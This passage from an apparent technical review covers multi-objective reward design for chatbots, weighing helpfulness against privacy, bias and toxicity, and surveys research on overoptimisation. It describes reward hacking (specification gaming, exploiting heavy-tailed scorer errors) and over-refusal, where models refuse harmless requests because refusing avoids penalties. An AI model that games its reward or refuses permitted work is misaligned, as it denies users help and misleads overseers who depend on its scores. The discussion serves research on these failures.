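For example, a customer might ask a company's chatbot about a parcel that went to a neighbour. Reply A answers fully and discloses all the neighbour's details. Reply B discloses half of them and is less than half as helpful as A. Reply C is a refusal.

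| Reply | Help | Leak | help − 0.9 · leak | help − 1.1 · leak | help − 1.2 · leak² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a plain weighted penalty, no weight gives the compromise, B, the highest reward. B outscores the refusal only if the weight is below 0.8, and it outscores A only if the weight is above 1.2. A has the highest reward at every weight below 1, and the refusal has the highest at every weight above 1.

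Squaring the leak solves the problem. B's leak now counts a quarter as much as A's instead of half as much, and B has the highest reward at any weight between 0.8 and 1.6.

### The Pareto front

The geometry behind this example applies to any number of scores. The Pareto front is the set of results for which improving one score always worsens another. If the designer considers only single replies, all three are on the front, because switching from any one to another improves one score and worsens the other.

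On a graph with leakage along the bottom and helpfulness up the side, C is at the origin and A is at the top right. The straight line between them passes through the point where both scores are 0.5, and B lies just below that line. Choosing a weight sets the slope of a set of parallel lines, each joining points with the same reward. Higher lines have higher rewards, so the best reply is the one on the highest line. Whatever the slope, at least one of A and C is on a higher line than B, so no weight makes B the best reply. With more than one penalty, the lines become flat surfaces, but the argument is the same.

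A rubber band stretched around the three points would run straight from C to A, leaving B below that line. Mathematicians call the shape inside the band the convex hull. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the same term for the policies that score highest under at least one choice of weights. A weighted sum can find those policies, but it can't find one that lies below the line, as B does.

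### Random mixtures of replies

A language model can vary its replies, though. If it gives A half the time and C half the time, its average helpfulness and average leakage are both 0.5. This mix leaks as much as B and is more helpful. B is therefore inefficient when judged by averages, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states the general result that if policies can choose at random, the averages they can reach form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Every efficient average therefore has the highest reward, or ties for it, under some set of weights.

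This makes a common criticism of fixed weights less convincing. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that such weights miss the dents in the Pareto front. They consider this especially serious for language models, because the relation between a model's parameters and its scores is highly non-linear. But non-linearity doesn't imply that the set of reachable average scores has dents. A language model already picks its words at random, and a large enough one can approximate any mixture of replies. The non-linearity may make a good policy hard for the training algorithm to find, whatever the weights.

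The experiments in the same paper don't settle the question. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clear reasoning. In one method, they multiplied the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which was larger when the policy had just reached a new best combination of scores. They compared this with fixed weights in nine settings, and in four of them it did better on all three objectives. However, multiplying the whole reward doesn't change the ratio between the weights, and standard GRPO cancels the factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The improvement therefore didn't come from reaching trade-offs that fixed weights can't reach. Their second method moves weight from one objective to another during training. It outperformed three fixed settings, which are too few to show that no fixed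 weights would have done as well.

Other evidence on weighted sums is mixed. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that weighted sums covered the front irregularly in a language-model alignment task, and attributes this to the non-convexity of large neural networks. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) reports a bias-mitigation test on a standard set of census records, in which weighted sums produced a front much like that of a method designed to handle dents, but needed more weight settings. Coverage can also be uneven simply because evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced results, a problem *SURF* (2026) tries to correct. In the parcel example, all the weights from 0 to 0.99 lead to the same reply.

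That example also shows how little control a weight can give over a mixture. At a weight of exactly 1, A and C both earn 0, so every mixture of the two also earns 0, as do the policies of always leaking everything and always refusing. The half-and-half mixture maximises a weighted sum, as the theory guarantees, but so do all the others, and the reward does not favour it over them during training.

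A KL penalty breaks the tie. Suppose the starting model writes the three replies equally often and the KL penalty's factor β is 0.1. Under the exp(reward / β) rule described earlier, the best policy at a weight of 0.9 gives A 63% of the time, B 14% and C 23%. At a weight of 1.1, the figures for A and C swap. The switch from leaking to refusing is now gradual, and the designer can choose a point along it. B is still never the most likely reply under the plain penalty, but with the squared penalty and a weight of 1.2, the policy gives B 71% of the time.

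### When the average is the wrong target

Whether the designer should prefer B to the mixture depends on how harm grows with the amount leaked. B discloses half the neighbour's details every time, while the mixture discloses all of them half the time. If half an address is useless to a stalker, B is much safer, even though the average leakage is the same. If each detail does equal harm, the mixture is no worse than B and more helpful. If the first detail causes most of the harm, as when a reply names somebody's illness, a squared penalty would be a mistake because it barely penalises small leaks.

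*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives a medical example of the difference between averages and individual results. A treatment may cure a disease but have side effects, and each patient cares about their own outcome rather than the average over all patients.

Researchers distinguish two ways of calculating the objective: averaging each score over all outcomes and then combining the averages, or combining the scores for each outcome and then averaging the results. *AETDICE* (2026) points out that the order makes no difference to a weighted sum but matters for other formulas. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives, yet its combined score is zero in every episode. This can happen if the formula multiplies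 the two scores and, in each episode, the policy scores high on one objective, chosen at random, and zero on the other.

Chatbot training normally combines the penalties into a single reward for each reply, then raises the average reward across replies. A designer worried about severe leaks can therefore make the reward formula nonlinear without changing PPO or GRPO.

For agents that act over many steps, *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a further option, which is to apply the formula at every step and add up the results. Suppose an agent sends twenty messages about one person, and each discloses a different 5% of that person's details. Squaring the leak in each message gives a total penalty of 20 × 0.05² = 0.05, while squaring the total leak gives a penalty of 1. With the first method, the agent could disclose everything in small pieces and receive a twentieth of the penalty.

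### A squared penalty in practice

*Privacy-R1* compares the two kinds of penalty by training a small router rather than a language model. The router decides how much of a user's request a powerful outside model may see.

The user's request may contain names, dates, medical record numbers and other personal information. A weaker language model on the user's own system can read all of it safely. The software splits the request into sentences, and the router sends each one either to the local model or to the outside model, GPT-4o-mini. The local model then combines the answers. Sending more sentences out tends to improve the final response, but it exposes more personal information. The reward is

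reward = task − λ · leak²

Here, task is 1 if another language model judges the final response at least as good as a target response, and 0 otherwise. A powerful model that saw the whole request wrote the target response. Leak is the share of the personal details that reached the outside model, and λ is the penalty weight, normally 5. The router first learned to imitate a cautious rule that never sends a sentence containing personal information to the outside model. It then trained on the reward with PPO.

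The researchers tested the router on real requests from chatbot users and on a new medical set, for which a language model had inserted invented personal details into 1,020 anonymised conversations between patients and doctors. In one comparison on the medical set, they replaced leak² with leak. The local model was Qwen2-7B, and a leak counted as severe if it exposed more than 80% of the details in a request.

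| Penalty | Responses as good as the target | Requests with a severe leak |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.1% | 16.2% |
| Squared | 88.4% | 1.1% |

Quality was almost identical, but severe leaks were about fifteen times as common with the linear penalty. The parcel example predicts this, since a linear penalty doesn't favour several partial leaks over one complete leak.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. The paper implies, but doesn't state, that both versions used a weight of 5. At that weight, a router loses more than 4 points for a severe leak under the linear penalty and gains only 1 for doing the task well. A router that maximised its reward would never leak so much under either formula. If 16.2% of requests leaked more than 80% of their details, average leakage was at least 13%, so the average linear reward was at most 0.881 − 5 × 0.13 = 0.23. A router that kept every sentence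 local would have scored 0.60. Either the linear version had a much lower weight, or its training stopped far short of the best policy. The squared penalty worked better in this experiment, but the result doesn't show what the best router under each formula would do.

The researchers also trained a separate router for each of five weights, all with the squared penalty.

| Penalty weight λ | Responses as good as the target | Average leakage |
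|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 79.2% | 1.2% |

Each increase in the weight reduced both leakage and quality, so here the weight did work as a control. Its effect was uneven, though, as raising the weight from 2 to 5 cut leakage by 1.8 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 10 cut it by 6.7. A designer who wanted leakage below 5% would have had to find the right weight by trial and error. At higher weights, quality also fell more for each point of leakage removed, by about half a point between weights 5 and 10 and about 1.3 points between 10 and 20. The front formed by the averages does not curve inward, apart from a small reversal in the middle that could easily be chance with 204 test requests.

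With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model, *Privacy-R1* outperformed PAPILLON, an earlier system that rewrites the whole request to remove personal information. On the medical set, 89.5% of its responses were as good as the target and average leakage was 5.1%, compared with 82.0% and 9.2% for PAPILLON. When the researchers simply removed the personal details and sent the rest of each request to GPT-4o-mini, 77.2% of the responses to ordinary requests matched the target, with no leakage. The trained router did worse on both measures with the smallest local model, Llama-3.2-1B, matching the target in 62.5% of responses and leaking 25.0% of the details. The reward compares the router's choices only with one another, and a much better option may not be among them.

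The experiment covers only single requests and two destinations, and the researchers warn against using the router where any leak is unacceptable. It is still some of the best evidence available on the shape of a penalty, because it reports severe cases separately from the average. But a chatbot trained on its own replies might respond differently to a squared penalty, since it can change its behaviour in far more ways than a router choosing between two destinations.

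### The dispute over a single number

The limits of weighted sums are part of a wider argument about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities could arise from maximising a reward. For example, a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and stop others from stealing them. The paper also claims that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk.

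Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that many tasks need a separate reward for each objective. They point to trade-offs that no weighting can reach, and to strict priorities, such as ranking policies by privacy first and using helpfulness only to break ties, which no single number can represent in general. They add that a system that has learned about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its users' priorities change, and can explain a decision by stating what it gave up. They also consider it dangerous to build very capable systems that maximise one number, because a designer is unlikely to get that number right at the first attempt.

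In practice, a weighted sum can often act like a strict priority. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on training search agents, adds a bonus of at most 0.25 for finding useful documents to an answer score between 0 and 1, so a completely correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. The priority is only partial, because an answer that scores 0.5 with the full bonus beats one that scores 0.6 with none. For privacy, suppose the penalty depends on the fraction of ten private details that a reply leaks, so the smallest possible leak is 0.1. With a privacy weight of 11, even that leak subtracts 1.1, which is more than a perfectly helpful reply can gain. Any reply that leaks a detail therefore scores below a refusal.

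The weighted sum no longer imitates a strict privacy-first rule when the designer compares whole policies. Suppose the first policy never leaks and averages 0.50 for helpfulness, while the second leaks a single detail in 1% of its replies and averages 0.60. With the same weight of 11, the penalty for that leak is 1.1, so the second policy's average reward is 0.60 − 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.589, which is higher than the first policy's 0.50. A designer who put privacy strictly first would choose the first policy.

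Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this. They consider a designer who measures several rewards and ranks policies by applying some rule to the average of each reward. A single ordinary reward function, which depends only on the current situation and action, can reproduce that ranking only if the rule is a weighted sum. Such a function therefore cannot express strict priorities, except in a few trivial cases. It also cannot rank policies by their worst average, by how many targets they meet, or by helpfulness once average leakage is within a limit.

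The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group's members. Harsanyi assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, judges risky options by their expected value. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's values must then be a weighted sum of its members' values.

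The answer depends on what it means for a reward to express a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. They show that if it only has to make the wanted policy the best one, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation. This is compatible with the claim by Silver and colleagues that a reward can in principle encode any behaviour. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. Their reasoning seems right for chatbots. The easier test also has little practical value, because to write a reward that singled out the right reply to every prompt, a designer would already have to know all those replies.

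Curved penalties remain possible for a chatbot despite a second theorem in the paper. The theorem is that no ordinary reward can make an agent averse to risk by bending its total reward, because only rescaling and adding a constant are possible. But Skalse and Abate note an exception for tasks shaped like a tree, in which different paths never rejoin. Writing a reply has this shape, since each new token produces a longer text that the model could have reached in only one way. They attach little importance to the exception because a designer would usually need detailed knowledge of the environment to use it. For a chatbot, however, a program can read the finished reply and square its leak. Only the theorem about rules for averages therefore seriously restricts the designer of a chatbot's reward.

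*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of such a rule. An agent moves between a central room and two side rooms. From the centre it must go to one of the side rooms, and from a side room it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side room and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. The agent can solve the task by tossing a coin to choose between its two available moves, because it then spends a third of its time in each room.

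Now suppose the agent earns 1 point for each moment in the centre and a fixed weight for each moment in a side room. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in the centre, which leaves too little for the side rooms. If either is above 1, the best policy stays in the side room with the higher weight. If both are exactly 1, every room earns the same, so all policies tie. This is the only case in which the correct policy is among the best. Constrained training responds by changing the weights as it goes, and it can treat the parcel example's tie at a weight of 1 similarly.

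A KL penalty would break this tie too, but nothing guarantees that the policy it favours is the one that meets the designer's requirement.

### Letting one harm pay for another

A further, moral objection is that the weights can let a benefit to one person offset harm to another. With weights of 1 on toxicity and 2 on leakage, reducing a reply's toxicity from 0.4 to 0 offsets a 0.2 increase in its leakage of personal details, so the reward stays the same. The user may get a more polite answer while a neighbour outside the conversation loses privacy and gets nothing in return.

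Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object to weighted sums in general because they treat values as interchangeable, so a high score on one can hide a serious violation of another. They want firm requirements on safety, law and privacy to take effect before the system optimises anything else. In one of their examples, a hospital's compliance officer needs a quick briefing for the board about a suspected leak of patient data, and the urgency of the request shouldn't justify disclosing patients' records.

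Bao and colleagues' evidence is weaker than the argument. They gave four models 91 difficult prompts involving conflicting values, disagreement or missing information, and judged that only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly. But they didn't compare models trained with and without a weighted sum, so something other than the weighted sum could be the cause. They also cite a finding that about 40% of the code from an early version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, had security flaws. That version had learned by imitating public code, so a trade-off inside a reward can't explain the flaws.

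The usual reply is that any choice implies a trade-off, whether or not the designer writes it down. A chatbot that answers questions about people will sometimes disclose something it shouldn't, so a company that releases it has accepted some leakage in return for usefulness. Only a chatbot that says nothing about anybody avoids this trade-off. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, for their kind of problem, the best policy under a set of limits also maximises some weighted sum. On this view, a designer who sets a limit has implicitly chosen weights, and it is more honest to write them down.

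This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify using the same weights everywhere, because the weights implied by a limit depend on the circumstances. If a new model could gain twice as much helpfulness from each leaked detail, a fixed weight might allow more leaks. A limit would hold leakage at the same level, and the implied weight would rise. People who say that privacy is not for sale may mean that they accept a small, unavoidable risk but deny that more useful answers for other people would justify a larger one. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't refute them, because it assumes that only each person's expected value matters, and they care about how the harm is distributed.

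A designer can also prevent trades between harms without giving up on a single number. One option is to penalise only the worst harm in each reply:

reward = help − w · (the largest of bias, toxicity and leak)

If only the largest of the three penalties counts, and that is the penalty for the leak, making the reply more polite doesn't change the reward. The policy therefore has no reason to reduce the two smaller harms until the largest has fallen to their level. Helpfulness can still offset a leak, and the three scores must be on comparable scales, which is as much a moral judgement as choosing weights. Squaring each penalty separately is a milder choice. Lower toxicity can still offset more leakage, but each further increase in the leak adds more to the penalty than the last. At equal weights, raising the leak from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the penalty, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds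 0.17.

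## What happens when a model is optimised hard against the combined score?

A designer can choose a sound formula and still train the wrong behaviour, because every score in it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about. A toxicity classifier's output stands in for the offence a reply would cause, and a count of names and phone numbers stands in for lost privacy.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In training, it appears as overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising but the real quality of the replies falls beyond some point. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well in a way that the designer did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following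 the track.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures partly to compression. A scorer reduces a complicated goal to one number, so very different replies can get the same score. For example, a pattern search for personal details would give 0 to a tactful answer, a refusal and a leak that contains no name or number.

Random error in a score is not enough to make training harmful, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case in which a proxy equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. If both are measured from their averages, then

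expected true value = proxy value × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise)

With equal variances, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Training therefore raises the true value by half as much as the proxy, but the true value never falls as the proxy rises. A fall requires some other kind of flaw, and three theoretical results describe possible ones.

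### Harms left out of the score

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so once they are all in use, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The machine optimises its objective until no further improvement is possible.

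If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective. That would raise the objective, so the state would not be final.

The paper's example is a content recommendation system. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. The system's objective includes only the first two. The starting values below are illustrative, with 0 as the lowest level.

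| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's objective | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective and the true total both rise at first, so a designer who checked halfway through would see nothing wrong. By the end, the objective has more than tripled, but the true total is lower than at the start.

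A second theorem gives the condition for the loss to be arbitrarily large, provided that the missing attribute can fall low enough. For every level of true value, the achievable states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, gains in other attributes cannot make up for an unlimited loss of one attribute.

The theorem suggests that a chatbot trained with penalties for bias and toxicity but none for privacy would leak more private details wherever disclosing them makes a reply more helpful. Its assumptions only partly fit this case, because politeness and privacy don't obviously compete for the same resources, and a leak can't get worse than disclosing everything. A KL penalty also keeps training well short of the extreme. The theorem is a good reason to include a term for any harm that can make replies more helpful, but it doesn't prove that every omission does damage.

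Including every term does not guarantee a good outcome either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to machines whose objectives include all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which the state they rank highest can still be catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest repeatedly revising the objective as the balance between attributes changes.

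### When a proxy cannot be gamed

A designer might accept a proxy that is crude but never misleading, and Skalse and colleagues asked when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy ignores the kitchen but is not hackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

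The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans just the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time. The first scores 1 point under the proxy and the second scores 0.5 on average, but the owner would give them 1 and 1.5.

The paper's main theorem generalises this. If a set of policies includes every small variation of some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so policies with equal reward lie along parallel lines, as in the graph of helpfulness against leakage. If the lines for the proxy cross those for the true reward at any angle, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the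 other. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because that set still includes every small variation of some policy.

By this standard, a designer who sets the privacy weight to 2.1 when it should be 2 has a hackable reward, although the damage would probably be slight. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues also think it may be too strict, and they stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. The theorem doesn't strictly cover real language models, because a network can't adjust its probabilities independently in every possible context. It is still useful because it shows that we can't assume a reward that covers only a few measurable harms will be incomplete but otherwise harmless.

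### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy among replies that the scorers judge fairly accurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail, depending on whether the scorers' errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the size of the error grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

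Suppose that some replies score t points too high, and training raises their combined probability to 1/t. They then add about 1 point to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence that this costs depends on how rare the replies were at the start:

KL divergence ≈ p · [log(p / q) − 1]

where q is the old probability and p the new one. The table compares a heavy-tailed case, in which q is 1/t², with a light-tailed one, in which q is e^(−t).

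| Error t | New probability | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

If the reward error has a light tail, gaining an extra point of reward takes about the same KL divergence from the starting model however extreme the error. With a heavy tail, the divergence needed falls towards zero as the error becomes more extreme, so even a strict KL penalty hardly discourages the policy from exploiting it. The same is true for 10 extra points or 10,000. Such a policy behaves like the starting model almost all the time, so its replies are no better on average, even though its reward is enormous.

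Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality. A classifier that reacts to the names of minority groups, for instance, makes most of its errors on particular subjects.

The researchers then examined two open reward models. One scored 30,000 random strings of tokens, and the other scored random strings as well as 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for high-scoring nonsense, but the strings they found were so improbable that writing them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Catastrophic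 failure of this kind therefore seems unlikely with reward models like these.

A policy can't raise a bounded reward without limit. Classifier probabilities and shares of leaked details already lie between 0 and 1, so the penalties in a combined reward are mostly bounded, but a raw helpfulness score may not be. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) bounds the helpfulness score too, by using the probability that people would prefer the reply to a reference reply. A policy can still overoptimise a bounded reward, because a bad reply can get a top score.

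### Where combined scores stop tracking quality

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation with a single reward. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so a large reward model played the part of the human judges and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, trained policies against the smaller models, and checked the replies with the large one. Its score rose and then fell, following

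true score = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. (This β is not the KL penalty's factor.) The formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β, which puts the peak later and higher. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early: it didn't improve the true score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

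Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) extended this to combined rewards, which they believe nobody had studied before, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (ICLR 2024). They trained GPT-2 on about 35,000 examples to write the next line of everyday conversations. The reward combined two scores. One, METEOR, measures how closely the line matches what the real speaker said, allowing for synonyms. The other is 1 if a classifier assigns the line the same intent as the real one, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

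Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on METEOR alone and on intent alone, with no KL penalty. In both cases, a separate measure of quality rose and then fell. They call the score at which the decline begins the proxy point. The two scores are correlated, so training on one also moves the other. When the researchers fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores together, it peaked at about 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the proxy points found individually. These joint values worked better as targets than the individual ones.

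Fixed weights can't make training stop at such a target. A weight of 1 on intent rewards a rise from 0.44 to 0.46 as much as one from 0.48 to 0.50, even if only the first reflects better replies. The remedy was to let the weights change during training. The most successful version, ξ-PPO, trains the policy to bring both scores to their targets while staying close to the starting model. Each score's weight can range from −1 to 1, rising while the score is below its target and falling while it is above. A negative weight pushes the score back down. Another version, μ-PPO, only requires each score to reach its target. Its weights range from 0 to 1, so it can stop pushing a score up but can't push it down.

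Both versions ended with higher quality than PPO with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the fixed weights were the best found in ten trial runs, the same number the researchers used to locate the proxy points. ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead of μ-PPO, whose intent score had drifted past its target. Capping both scores while maximising their weighted sum did less well, probably because training became unstable. When training ran three times as long, quality held up better with ξ-PPO than with fixed weights, which suit only the training length they were tuned for.

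The targets have to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality improve faster at first but level off sooner, and setting them 10% too high brought back overoptimisation. Finding them also requires measuring true quality repeatedly, which for a real chatbot would mean asking people. To save training runs, the researchers tried a search method that adjusts the targets during a single run. In a test with three scores, this method beat tuned fixed weights with a third of the total training steps, although in one example it settled on targets that were only locally optimal.

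The experiment's "true" quality score was an average of six automatic measures, three for word overlap with the real line and three for the variety of the text. Moskovitz and colleagues chose it so that Goodhart's law would hold for both scores, not to model human preferences. The experiment therefore can't show whether or how soon people would notice a decline. It shows that when there is a decline, correlation between the scores moves the point where it starts, and that adaptive weights can hold a small policy near that point.

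Neither score measured a harm, and ξ-PPO, the winning method, would need a change before it could handle one. If a designer set a toxicity target of 0.02 and the policy reached 0.01, ξ-PPO's weight would turn negative and reward the policy for becoming slightly more toxic. The one-sided rule in μ-PPO suits harms better because it would stop rewarding further reductions once toxicity fell below the level the classifier can reliably detect, without pushing toxicity back up.

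A more recent experiment tested what happens when a designer subtracts a penalty from a reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used GRPO to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on

reward = reward-model score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used three values of λ, the penalty's weight (0, 4 and 8), with four runs at each. The penalty shortened the replies, as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and give fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers argue that penalising one feature redirects training pressure onto correlated features, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

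Some of the effect may have a simpler explanation. A short reply has less room for caveats or for working towards an answer, so it may sound surer and be wrong more often without any redirected pressure. The penalty was also severe. With λ at 4, cutting 100 tokens from a reply could raise its score by 4 points, and by the usual conversion, people prefer a reply with a 4-point lead over its rival 98% of the time. Either way, the designer would have seen the measured problem shrink and might have missed the damage elsewhere.

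Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed collection of replies can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true reward of every reply in the collection is known. The damage appears only in the trained policy's own replies, which differ from those in the collection. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it worked. For a bias, toxicity or privacy penalty, the precaution is to test the trained policy's own replies for all three harms, and for accuracy and helpfulness, whenever one weight changes.

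### Refusal, silence and surface neutrality

A refusal incurs none of the three penalties, as in the customer-service example. Refusing harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal, is the best-documented side effect of penalising harm. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, describe it as a common result of safety training and note that teaching models to reason before they answer has only partly reduced it.

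Some rewards make refusing the better bet. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out one, for models that read both images and text, that has this flaw by design:

| Request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| Ambiguous | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Refusing an ambiguous request always scores 1.5 points more than answering it, whatever the image contains. The reward can also favour refusing harmless requests that the policy can't confidently recognise as harmless. If a request is risky with probability p and otherwise harmless, refusing scores 4.5p − 1.5 on average and answering scores 1.5 − 4.5p. Refusing therefore scores higher whenever p is above one third, even though a request with p = 0.4 is probably harmless. A revised version of the reward lowers the score for refusing an ambiguous request to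 −0.2 and adds credit for covering the content of a reference answer.

These figures establish an incentive but don't show how far a trained model follows it. Kim and Kumar measured one case, though with an unusual reward. They wanted a model to think through the harmful reading of a request before deciding how to answer, so on harmful requests they rewarded harmful content in the reasoning and safety in the final answer. On harmless requests, they rewarded helpfulness instead. In an early version, they added the scores for reasoning and answer and applied the total to every token. Answers to harmful requests stayed safe, but the reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless requests, and answers to harmless requests became less helpful. Training became stable when they applied the reasoning reward only to reasoning tokens and the answer reward only to answer tokens. The resulting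 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and refusal among the open models of its size in their tests.

Kim and Kumar also mixed harmless requests into training to keep the model from learning to refuse everything, a practice they took from *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025). That paper scored responses to harmful requests on safety and responses to harmless or ambiguous requests on task completion. Under this scheme, refusing a harmless question earns a low score instead of simply avoiding every penalty. Using separate scores gave a better balance than using one general preference score for every request. Training with a three-penalty reward should probably include plenty of ordinary questions about people, groups and personal data that deserve a full answer.

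The remedies have not ended the problem. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (October 2026) examined how models represent requests internally. Harmful requests and wrongly refused ones were separable in some middle layers but increasingly entangled in deeper ones. This suggests that some of the information needed to tell them apart is present but gets lost before the model replies.

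Refusals can also hide unequal treatment. *Silenced Biases* (2025) found unfair preferences that ordinary question-and-answer tests had missed because the models refused to answer. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) notes that bias measures that look only at a reply's content miss bias in refusals. As with the job applications, scoring replies one at a time would miss a model that refused more medical questions from women than from men. A bias score for training therefore needs to compare refusal rates between groups as well as text.

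A more extreme possibility is that the model gives empty replies, which avoid every penalty just as refusals do. This concern comes from the formula, not from an experiment, and a helpfulness score should normally prevent the problem if it rates blank replies low. There is somewhat more evidence that the model might avoid talking about whole groups of people, as earlier detoxification methods caused models to do. But that evidence comes from toxicity training, and a combined reward might make the effect stronger or weaker.

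*Aligned but Blind* (2025) measured an example of surface neutrality, in which a model rejects open stereotypes but still makes biased associations. It compared a base model with a version trained to follow human preferences. The trained version showed less explicit bias, agreeing less with statements that link a racial group to something negative. But when the models had to assign the words "black" and "white" to negative and positive ideas, the base model linked "black" to the negative ideas 64.1% of the time and the trained model did so 91.4% of the time. Random assignment would give 50%.

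The words can also refer to colours, and according to the paper, the trained model reads them that way when the context is unclear. When the prompts included names associated with race, the trained model's figure fell to 38.5%. Some of the 91.4% may therefore reflect associations with darkness and light more than with people. The study also covers preference training in general, without a separate bias penalty. Even so, a classifier for openly stereotyped statements would have recorded only the improvement, which is another reason to distrust Deng and Ji's fairness result.

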